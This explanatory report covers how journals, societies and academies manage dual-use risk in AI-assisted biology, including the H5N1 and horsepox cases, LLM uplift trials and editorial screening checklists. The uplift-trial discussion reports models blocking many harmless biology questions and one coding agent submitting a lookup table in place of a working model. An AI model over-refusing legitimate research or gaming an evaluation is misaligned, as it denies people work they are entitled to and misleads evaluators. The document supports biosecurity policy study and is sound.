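# How Scientific Journals and Professional Societies Manage Dual-Use Risk from AI-Assisted Biology

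## What is dual-use biology research, and what does AI add?

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but has results that someone else could use to cause harm. Much of the biology of infectious disease is dual-use, because a vaccine developer and an attacker may want to know the same things about a pathogen. Since the early 2000s, scientific journals have had to decide how to handle manuscripts reporting such work, and scientific societies and national academies have advised on this. The early arrangements were designed for papers about laboratory work on pathogens. Artificial intelligence adds code, data and trained models to what biologists may publish, and it may also increase the number of people who can use them.

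The results of an epidemic simulation can be used for good or harm. At an April 2025 workshop, Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States described EpiCast, a program her laboratory built to model the spread of respiratory disease through a population of simulated individuals, each following simple rules (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). Models of this type informed decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly by showing where an intervention would fail. If a run showed that a planned intervention would break down in one city, a health department could use that result to decide what to reinforce, but a person with bad intentions could use it to find where the defences are weak.

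So much biology is dual-use in this loose sense that US officials defined narrower categories for special oversight. Under a May 2024 government policy, quoted by the National Academies, dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-sciences work whose results somebody could foreseeably misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP) is an altered pathogen that is "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people and likely to cause moderate to severe disease or death. An executive order rescinded the policy in May 2025, but both terms are still common. Neither definition sets a precise threshold for editors. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the workshop that a general threshold is hard to set because nobody can predict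 well how a design will perform in the laboratory or what a malicious reader would do with it.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Peer review is meant to remove errors, so it can make a hazardous paper a more reliable guide for someone who wants to misuse it. A journal that wants to check for potential misuse therefore needs a separate assessment, called dual-use review.

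### Two kinds of AI tool

Biological AI models learn from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, and researchers use them to predict or design biological molecules. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any model that can meaningfully manipulate large quantities of such data. Well-known examples from protein design include RFdiffusion, which generates new protein structures; ProteinMPNN, which proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into a given structure; and RoseTTAFold, which predicts the structure from the chain.

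These tools give the user a long list of candidate designs. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired an earlier National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, told the workshop that such designs are hypotheses on a computer, and that the worry begins when someone physically makes them. She thought design tools did well where the task was simple and examples were plentiful, but could not produce something as complex as a highly transmissible virus because the necessary data did not exist. She was speaking in spring 2025 and expected the models to improve as data accumulated. Pannu and colleagues, writing at about the same time, listed capabilities that would deserve concern in a biological AI model and found that researchers had fully realised and validated just one of their examples.

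General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text. They explain, summarise and plan across many fields, including biology. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that a chatbot answers a question by putting together pieces of information that the user might have failed to find with a search engine.

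Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models could let more people do what experts can already do, while biological design tools could extend what the most capable actors can do. Much of the later debate relies on this distinction. He called these risks largely speculative and asked for controlled studies to test them.

The two kinds of tool now work together. R&D World's *Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom* describes how an agent built on a language model can run a structure predictor such as AlphaFold 3 and act on the output. OpenAI has also trained a model, GPT-Rosalind, specifically for biology and drug discovery. Users may no longer need to know how to operate the specialised software, so editors can take less reassurance from the idea that only a handful of specialists could use a difficult computational method.

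### What a project releases, and when

Wet-lab research handles biological material, while in silico research is done on a computer and produces files. Researchers share these files through journals, but also through preprint servers (websites that post manuscripts before peer review), code repositories such as GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, data portals and conference talks.

The files differ in how much work they leave to the person who downloads them. A paper describes a method that the reader still has to reproduce. A DNA synthesis company can turn a genetic sequence into physical material, which is why Sandbrink wanted companies to screen every order. Others can use a dataset to train models that its creators never had in mind. Code runs more or less as it is, and others can adapt it. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the closest to a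 finished product because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer. Sandbrink pointed out that users can also remove any safeguards and share the altered version.

Sharing all this is normal. Feilim Mac Gabhann, who spoke at the workshop for the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, said that 98 percent of published computational studies release their code. Journals generally expect code and data because other scientists need them to check a result and build on it, and they make exceptions for biosecurity case by case. Withholding one component may not achieve much. Stuart raised the option of releasing a model while withholding some of its training data, but noted that this makes the model less useful for developing medicines and that a determined actor could retrain it on other data.

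People have also recently become able to do more with published text. Some developers publish only part of a tool's method, to protect its commercial value or limit misuse (AI Security Institute, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). The institute, a UK government body, worked with SecureBio to test how much protection withholding the rest gives. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four AI coding agents the training data for a biological AI tool, either the abstract or the full text of its paper, and twelve hours on one graphics processor without internet access.

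All four agents reproduced a closed-source molecular design tool to within about two percent of the original's score, and they did as well with the abstract as with the paper. On ProteinMPNN, the best agent averaged 101 percent of the original's score when working from the abstract and 109.5 percent when working from the paper. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex tool, and one submitted a lookup table of known structures instead of a working model. The average attempt cost $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

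Each score covers one function and one metric, which the agents could optimise for, and the agents may have seen the two public tools in training. The researchers also supplied the datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do with the text alone. Even so, a journal can no longer assume that leaving the code out of a paper will stop other people from recreating a simple tool.

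Many workshop participants stressed that release is immediate, worldwide and permanent, so the timing of any check on these files is important. The National Academies distinguish upstream oversight, which covers decisions before and during the research, from downstream dissemination, which covers decisions about sharing the results. Journals have most of their power at the downstream stage.

| Stage | Who decides | What journals and societies can do |
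|---|---|---|
| Funding | Funders and their reviewers | Societies and academies can advise funders; journals have no role |
| Approval and planning | The researchers' institution | Societies can train members and set norms of conduct |
| The research itself | The research team | Societies can offer advice; journals can publish their policies in advance |
| Early release | Authors, preprint servers, code and model hosts | Societies can set rules for their own conferences |
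| Submission and review | Editors, with advice from reviewers | Journals can order a dual-use review, ask for changes or decline the paper |
| Publication | Editors and publishers | Journals can decide which data, code and weights must accompany the paper |
| After publication | Anyone with a copy | Journals can correct or retract, but copies remain |

By the time a manuscript reaches an editor, the researchers have finished the work and may already have posted a preprint and a code repository. Many workshop participants therefore wanted risk assessment to start much earlier, although the workshop's official topic was dissemination.

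The bodies in the right-hand column overlap. A publisher owns or runs journals, and may be a company, such as Springer Nature, or a non-profit. Editors decide what a journal prints. Some edit full-time, and others are working scientists who edit alongside their research. Peer reviewers advise them on individual manuscripts, and an editorial board, a standing panel of specialists, advises them on harder cases and on policy. Membership societies represent a discipline, hold its conferences and often own its journals. For example, the American Association for the Advancement of Science publishes *Science*, and the American Society for Microbiology publishes several microbiology journals. A society that owns journals can change their review policy, its conference rules and its code of ethics together. National academies elect distinguished scientists as members and advise governments. They influence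 publishing mostly through reports and meetings, though the US National Academy of Sciences also has its own journal.

### How far has AI widened access?

An editor weighing a risky result has to guess how much skill a reader would need to exploit it, and that guess changes if language models supply the skill. The best direct evidence on whether they do comes from one randomised trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, they had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,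 while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block hazardous answers. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction or protocols. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the language-model group (5.2 percent) completed the central tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

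The other results tended to favor the language-model group. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the rest, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the language-model group had completed the step. A pooled analysis of the tasks, which the team added after seeing the data, estimated the group's success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the rest, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some hindrance) to 2.62.

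That range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the central tasks. The result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on the average novice, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one. Participants also did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one piece of work, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attempt.

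The results are very different for problems solved on paper or a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and coding problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The study had 57 participants and used models of the same generation as those in the trial. The usual explanation for the gap between the two results is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work and that is hard to convey in text. This explanation is consistent with one finding from the trial, that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

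Tacit knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks for one task that began with a purely computational choice of materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having chosen correctly, but the new one found that only 29 had both a correct choice and a workable method for their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. That rate probably overstates how often novices in general would succeed with the right materials and method, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Wrong advice from the models accounts for part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge"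 Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience protects less than people assume. Both pieces come from SecureBio, which works to reduce such risks, and neither reports a new experiment on people.

Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models. Automation could also change what such a trial measures. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan and run molecular biology experiments from plain-language requests. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still prepared the reagents and dealt with some equipment failures, and that the AutoDNA work did not measure or demonstrate any benefit to novices.

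The main evidence about current models comes from what their developers publish. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic has since graded its models on two levels. The lower, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns novel ones. In July 2026 Anthropic said that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. A month earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability.

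These gradings do not contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues measured what ordinary novices achieved with 2025 models, whereas Anthropic says it "treats" a model as capable. That is a decision about precautions, and it can rest on a failure to rule the capability out. A developer also grades its own models, and its grades change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a revised threshold for novel weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company used the same document to disclose that lapse and downgrade its February verdict. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

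Ordinary users' access also depends on filters that the trial switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless questions, but kept them for dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Harmful requests remain hard to tell from harmless ones. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, describes several cases, one involving a grant application, in which the company could not tell whether a scientist was working on weapons or medicine and blocked the activity anyway.

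## How did journals come to judge security risks?

Editors first faced the question in earnest in 2001 and 2002. In 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper on an altered mousepox virus that killed mice normally resistant to it. Mousepox does not endanger people, but someone could in principle try the same alteration on smallpox. Holtcamp noted in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information on smallpox that might have helped them judge the danger. In 2002 another team reported making poliovirus by chemical synthesis. An attacker might therefore no longer need a sample of a virus, and could get round export controls on pathogens. Piers Millett of the iGEM Foundation, which runs a student competition in genetic engineering, later made this point at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Governance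 of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018).

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax attacks in the United States happened between the publication of the two papers. Scientists and some politicians began to ask whether journals might be helping terrorists.

### The editors' statement of 2003

The American Society for Microbiology, whose journals had faced the problem earlier than most, urged the US National Academy of Sciences to bring editors and security experts together. The academy and a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, held a public workshop on 9 January 2003. Schatz's *Science publishing versus security* reports that John Marburger, the White House science adviser, warned there that governments could outlaw biological weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. He also thought that earlier restraints on scientific information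 offered little guidance, because people had long assumed that biomedical products were benign.

A smaller group of editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day. Their meeting led to the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), which its signatories released in Denver on 15 February. Not all 32 signatories were editors, although people often call it a statement by 32 editors. They included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* (the journal of the National Academy of Sciences), as well as researchers, government officials and the head of the American Library Association's office for intellectual freedom.

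They made four main commitments:

- Journals would go on publishing papers in enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work.
- Editors would deal responsibly with security issues in submitted papers and get better at spotting them.
- Journals would design a suitable process for reviewing such papers. Some already had one that others could copy.
- If an editor concluded that the potential harm of publication outweighed the potential benefit to society, the authors would have to modify the paper or the journal would not publish it.

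The first and last commitments conflict in the hardest cases, because the details that let a colleague reproduce a result may also let an attacker do so. Nearly everyone at the meeting agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, but the group admitted it could not capture that information "with lists or definitions". Editors therefore had to weigh harm against benefit with no agreed way to measure either.

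The microbiologist Stanley Falkow objected to this within three months in a *PNAS* editorial, *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines* (Falkow, 2003). The signatories could reply that a premature definition would have included harmless work and missed new dangers. They also had a political reason to act before the details were worked out. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some observers saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed US regulation.

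Ronald Atlas, the society's president, told reporters in Denver that the group was asking all journals to follow, Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. Few did so formally. In a later survey, which Holtcamp described in 2012, 7.7 percent of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written dual-use policy.

### Why the Fink report left publication to scientists

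In 2004, a committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US academies, advised the government not to regulate scientific publishing and to trust scientists and journals to screen papers for security risks. Its report on biotechnology and terrorism is usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had signed the editors' statement.

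Journals came to judge security risks mainly because biological information and tools had already spread so widely that rules for US researchers alone would have little effect, according to a summary of the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Some journals had also begun to screen papers. Atlas, who helped write the report, was still stressing the limits of national rules in 2012, when he told Holtcamp that the United States could classify its own research but nobody else's.

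The committee did want compulsory checks before some experiments began. It listed seven types of experiment, such as making a pathogen more lethal or a vaccine ineffective, that would need approval from an institutional biosafety committee. Around 400 US institutions already had such committees to oversee work with recombinant DNA. The committee also proposed an international forum to spread similar measures abroad.

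Self-governance suited existing US policy. Under a 1985 presidential directive, researchers could publish the results of fundamental research freely unless the government classified them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes the directive as leaving no option between free publication and classification. If the government disliked a paper but could not sensibly classify it, it could only ask the journal for help.

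Critics doubted that scientists would put security first. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, said that pathogen researchers left to themselves "will disregard the public interest". The bioethicist Michael Selgelid objected more mildly that scientists usually have no training in security and may be unable to assess the risk even if they want to. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to give advice. Its members had security clearance and could recommend what a journal should do, but they had no power to enforce their recommendations.

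### Wein and Liu's model of the milk supply

The first public test of this arrangement involved a mathematical model of an attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and his graduate student Yifan Liu built the model. It estimated that such an attack could harm hundreds of thousands of people, and it helped to show where the dairy industry was vulnerable. Wein wanted the government to tighten security. According to Stanford FSI's *From "cow to consumer," milk supply needs better security, says Wein*, he argued that milk processing was as exposed to terrorism as chemical production, yet many of its protective measures were voluntary.

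*PNAS* was preparing to publish the paper when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked it not to. The journal delayed the paper for four weeks and published it in late June 2005 (McCook, 2005). Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote an accompanying editorial.

HHS feared that an attacker could use the analysis as easily as a regulator. In his editorial *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005), Alberts acknowledged that the paper raised important questions about what belongs in the open literature. According to Holtcamp's summary, he defended publication because the public should know about the danger and because free scientific inquiry makes people safer in the end.

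Because the study was a model, readers could use its conclusions about weak points straight away, as with the EpiCast epidemic simulations. This supports the department's concern, although an attacker would still have to obtain the toxin and carry out the attack. It also supports the case for publication, because the people who could fix the weak points were spread across farms, dairies and government agencies, and a confidential memo might have reached few of them or failed to persuade them to spend money.

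Removing part of the paper would not have solved the problem either. Editors can sometimes make a dangerous experiment safer to publish by cutting the methods and keeping the finding, but here the finding was both the sensitive part and the reason to publish. The National Academies' *Addressing Foodborne Threats to Health* (2006) recounts that Wein had already described the scenario in a *New York Times* opinion article in May. Much of the finding was therefore public, and a longer delay could have protected only the details.

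The earlier checks that the Fink committee wanted would probably have missed Wein and Liu's work. The committee's seven categories covered experiments, and Wein and Liu had no pathogen for a biosafety committee to inspect. A journal editor was therefore likely to be the first person with both a reason to ask about misuse and the power to stop publication.

The dispute produced no new rule, but it set an example of how an editor might handle such a request, by pausing to hear the government's concerns, making an independent decision and defending it in print. In the same year, the NSABB decided not to oppose publication of details about the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus.

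### The H5N1 influenza papers

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but around 60 percent of those with a known infection had died. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both groups. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

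Reviewers and editors at the two journals recognised that the research could be misused, and the US government asked the NSABB for advice. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS passed this on as a non-binding request, which NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made public on 20 December.

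In an article in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members judged the potential harm to be unusually large, because an H5N1 virus that spread easily between people and stayed as deadly could cause a catastrophic pandemic. They also saw a benefit in reporting that the virus could adapt to mammals, since nobody had been sure of this before. Publishing that conclusion without the methods seemed to keep most of the benefit at much less risk. They called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

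Paul Keim, the board's chair, told CIDRAP News in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) that the details would eventually get out, as those of nuclear weapons had. He said that withholding the details was not censorship. He wanted to give vaccine and drug developers a head start and allow time for a wider debate.

Both journals would consider redaction only if legitimate researchers could still get the missing parts. Health officials monitoring bird flu, for example, might want to know which mutations to look for. Alberts, who by now edited *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government wrote a transparent plan for supplying the details to responsible scientists. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, also insisted that influenza researchers needed access. Fouchier's team disagreed with the board but "grudgingly"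 prepared a shortened version.

The government said it was working on a secure way to share the details, but it had none ready. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to suspend this type of H5N1 research for 60 days to leave time for discussion, but the suspension lasted about a year.

#### The WHO meeting

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both the full and the redacted manuscripts, then tried to work out how restricted access would operate. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, run the scheme, deliver the material securely to laboratories around the world and keep it confidential afterwards. Each country's laws would complicate the task.

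The group concluded that nobody could build such a scheme quickly enough. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing information anyway, because the methods were not new. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers but thought such a scheme might be useful in future. Proposals for managed access have since revived the idea.

Most of the group also favoured publishing both papers in full once the public understood the reasons and experts had reviewed the safety issues. Keim and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support this, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. The meeting was a good test of whether redaction was practical, but less so of whether publication was safe, because the organisers had asked participants to find workable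 solutions and leave the wider debate aside.

Ebright thought that nobody should have done the experiments, but he also saw little point in restricting the papers by this stage. He told Scientific American, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, that many influenza researchers had already read the papers and that stricter safety and security rules for the research were more urgent.

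#### The board changes its advice

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the government asked the board to review them again. At a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March, the members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper.

The majority reasoned that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, because they did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also cited new evidence suggesting that knowledge of specific mutations could improve surveillance, and warned that withholding the data could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. NSABB (2012) acknowledged that the papers still raised dual-use concerns.

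Kenneth Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a blunter explanation. He said the government had found that it "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency wanted to run one. This account is compatible with the official one. New information may have persuaded some members that the risk was lower. Any remaining doubts had also become harder to act on. The board had originally chosen between full publication and partial publication with controlled access, but by March the alternative to full publication was, in practice, to withhold the details from nearly everyone.

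Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, said the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions, an accusation NIH answered by saying it had planned the meeting to give the manuscripts the most rigorous scientific review possible, according to CIDRAP News in *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. On 20 April the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice.

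#### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government, however, said Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in the United States, because doing so counted as exporting sensitive technology. Fouchier regarded the work as basic research, which the export rules exempt. In mid-April, CIDRAP News ran a headline saying he planned to defy the law and publish anyway. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence before the end of the month.

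The argument continued in court after publication. A Dutch district court upheld the licence requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether a scientist needs permission to submit such a paper. The US board could only advise, but Dutch officials claimed the legal power to stop the manuscript from leaving the country. If they were right, a foreign journal could accept a paper that its author was not legally allowed to send.

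#### Publication and its consequences

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full. Editors have almost always published similar work in full since then, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. They usually ask authors to add details about safety and security precautions, and often print an editorial on the scientific value of the research.

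US officials then turned to funding. On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to review research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that this policy would have caught the H5N1 projects at the proposal stage. In February 2013, a further HHS framework set conditions for funding certain H5N1 experiments, including that the researchers expected to share their results widely. If officials thought a result would be too dangerous to publish, they were supposed to withhold the money at the start. This avoided another argument over redaction, but only for research the government paid for.

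### The horsepox paper

A privately funded project made that gap obvious. In July 2017 *Science* reported that David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada had constructed horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is harmless to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before its eradication in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, officially hold smallpox virus. Evans's critics feared his work would make it easier for someone else to recreate the smallpox virus.

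Several people wrote to journals urging them not to publish the paper, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*. Two leading journals had rejected it by August, according to Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017). The Defense One article argued that editors alone should not make such decisions and predicted, based on the H5N1 experience, that the paper would probably be published somewhere.

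*PLOS ONE* published the horsepox paper on 19 January 2018. Its publisher, PLOS, had sent the manuscript to a committee of PLOS editors and outside experts under its existing policy on dual-use research. PLOS asked them whether the paper might give someone new information for making smallpox. The committee concluded that the paper offered nothing new that specifically enabled this, because the work relied on known methods and materials. The members also saw a potential benefit for vaccine development and unanimously supported publication.

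Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, attacked this reasoning the next day in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). He argued that the researchers had solved several problems that nobody had solved before for this family of viruses, so the paper added more than the committee admitted. Evans had told the WHO that the work was "a stark demonstration" that someone could do the same with smallpox. Koblentz also rejected the claimed benefit, a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox. He saw no realistic market for one because the United States already stockpiled a safer smallpox vaccine and had signed a contract worth up to $532 million for more. He wanted the committee to publish any better evidence it had.

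Some virologists did not think the paper was a major technical advance, but Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox research, said it contained things he would not have known how to do.

Part of the dispute came from the question the committee chose to ask. A paper that contains no secrets can still help an attacker by collecting scattered techniques and showing that they work together. A committee that looks only for new information specific to smallpox may miss that kind of help. But an editor who applied Koblentz's broader test strictly would reject useful work, because a great deal of ordinary virology makes some dangerous project a little easier. His criticism of the claimed benefits is harder to answer. The committee relied on the potential for better vaccines, but its public statement gave no evidence that anybody was likely to develop one.

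The earlier rejections show that editorial judgement was also limited because each journal could decide only for itself. Koblentz wrote that other journals had turned the paper down at least partly because of biosecurity concerns. That account is second-hand, and editors reject manuscripts for many reasons. But even if security was the deciding factor, the authors were free to submit the paper elsewhere and needed only one acceptance.

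US rules might not have prevented the work either. The government's list of 15 agents included smallpox but not horsepox. A case study from Pandora Report (2024) concluded that US biosecurity policies, as written, would not have applied to the synthesis, though a biosafety or ethics review probably would have.

In October 2018, more than eight months after the horsepox paper became freely available, PLOS continued the debate by publishing four opinion articles on the case in *PLOS Pathogens*. Carolyn Coyne introduced them in *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018). She hoped the discussion would help people think about similar research in future.

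## What happens today when a manuscript raises a concern?

Journals have no common procedure for handling manuscripts that might help someone cause harm. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (February 2026), there is no international standard for weighing the risks of dual-use research against its benefits. Many editors and publishers have voluntarily begun to assess manuscripts for possible misuse, but practice is still uneven.

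Journals' published procedures follow roughly the same order. Authors declare a possible concern or an editor notices one, senior editors examine it, sometimes with advice from outside experts, and then someone decides whether to publish.

Suppose a team has trained an AI model to predict which changes to a respiratory virus could stop people's existing antibodies from recognising it. Vaccine developers would want these predictions, but an attacker might too. The team has written a paper and is ready to release the code and model weights with it.

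### What the authors declare

The team would face the broadest question at the Microbiology Society, a British membership body that publishes the *Journal of General Virology* and several other journals. The society's undated *Ethics policies* state that authors should disclose any potential dual-use or gain-of-function implications when they submit. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new property, such as the ability to spread more easily. The team would have to judge its own work, and an honest author would probably declare the antibody model.

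Other publishers ask mainly whether someone else has already judged the work. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice*, also undated, requires authors to disclose whether their study is "subject to consideration as dual use research of concern". They should also name the institutional committee that approved it and give the approval number if they have one. Springer, part of Springer Nature, asks authors in its undated policy *Dual Use Research of Concern* to disclose their study's regulatory status where relevant regulations exist, and to report the approving authority and reference number if the study falls under them.

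A purely computational team, like Wein and Liu with their milk model, may have no approval to report. The antibody team could therefore answer Springer's question about regulation truthfully without alerting the editor. Springer also expects all authors to be aware of dual-use concerns and to take steps to minimise misuse, but a submission form can't easily check this general duty.

Declarations also depend on authors recognising the danger, and WHO warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has dual-use potential. Those who do may expect a declaration to delay their paper, so a journal that relied on declarations alone would be least likely to receive them from careless or impatient authors.

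### The first check

Journals therefore screen manuscripts themselves. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the more elaborate systems. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes the system as of February 2023, when software searched manuscripts sent to the society's 16 journals for worrying keywords and phrases, including the names of select agents (the pathogens and toxins on a US government control list). People also read the manuscripts with a set of questions about possible misuse.

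The American Society for Microbiology's *Editor Checklist*, updated in July 2022, contains eight such questions. One is whether the paper focuses on a select agent. The others concern what the experiments produced:

- greater virulence
- a pathogen that evades the immune response
- resistance to a clinically useful antimicrobial drug
- greater stability, transmissibility or dissemination
- a change in the hosts or tissues a pathogen can infect
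- a reconstructed version of an eradicated or extinct agent or toxin
- a host population that is easier to infect

The list overlaps heavily with the Fink committee's seven categories of experiment. It adds the reconstruction of extinct agents but has no separate question about evading diagnostic tests or turning an agent into a weapon.

The antibody team might pass this check. If its virus is not a select agent, the answer to that question is no. The question about immune evasion applies to experiments that generate a pathogen, and the team has generated only predictions. A thoughtful editor would see that the predictions are relevant to immune evasion and flag the paper anyway, but a hurried one could correctly answer no to all eight questions.

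The checklist does mention code, under data availability. The editor confirms that authors have explained where readers can find any code or algorithms needed to replicate the study. An editor following the checklist would therefore make sure that the antibody team was sharing its code, but nothing on the list would prompt them to ask what else people might do with it.

PLOS checks manuscripts for potential risks at submission and may reject a paper at that point. It also expects editors and reviewers to watch for risks later. PLOS's *Publication ethics* guidance for editorial board members lists dual-use research among the problems that may require them to pause the review and contact the journal office.

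Peer reviewers read a paper more closely than anyone else at this stage, so they may spot a risk that a keyword search misses. In 2011, ASM's review forms had checkboxes for security concerns, and if a reviewer ticked one, an editor became involved in the decision. But journals usually choose reviewers for their scientific knowledge, and Selgelid's point that scientists lack security training applies to them too.

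A reviewer who is unsure about the antibody model can't ask a chatbot to assess the manuscript, because PLOS and the Microbiology Society both forbid reviewers to upload any part of a submission to generative AI tools. PLOS says its ban protects authors' ideas and confidentiality, since an AI developer might train a model on the uploaded text and the model might then reproduce it for other users. The ban also helps contain a hazardous manuscript, but it achieves little if the authors have already posted a preprint, which PLOS encourages.

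### Escalation and outside advice

When someone raises a concern, the Microbiology Society's staff pass the paper to the journal's editor-in-chief and an editorial board member who specialises in the paper's field. These two discuss it in detail and may seek external advice before full peer review begins. After peer review, the handling editor and the editor-in-chief go through the reviewers' comments together and decide.

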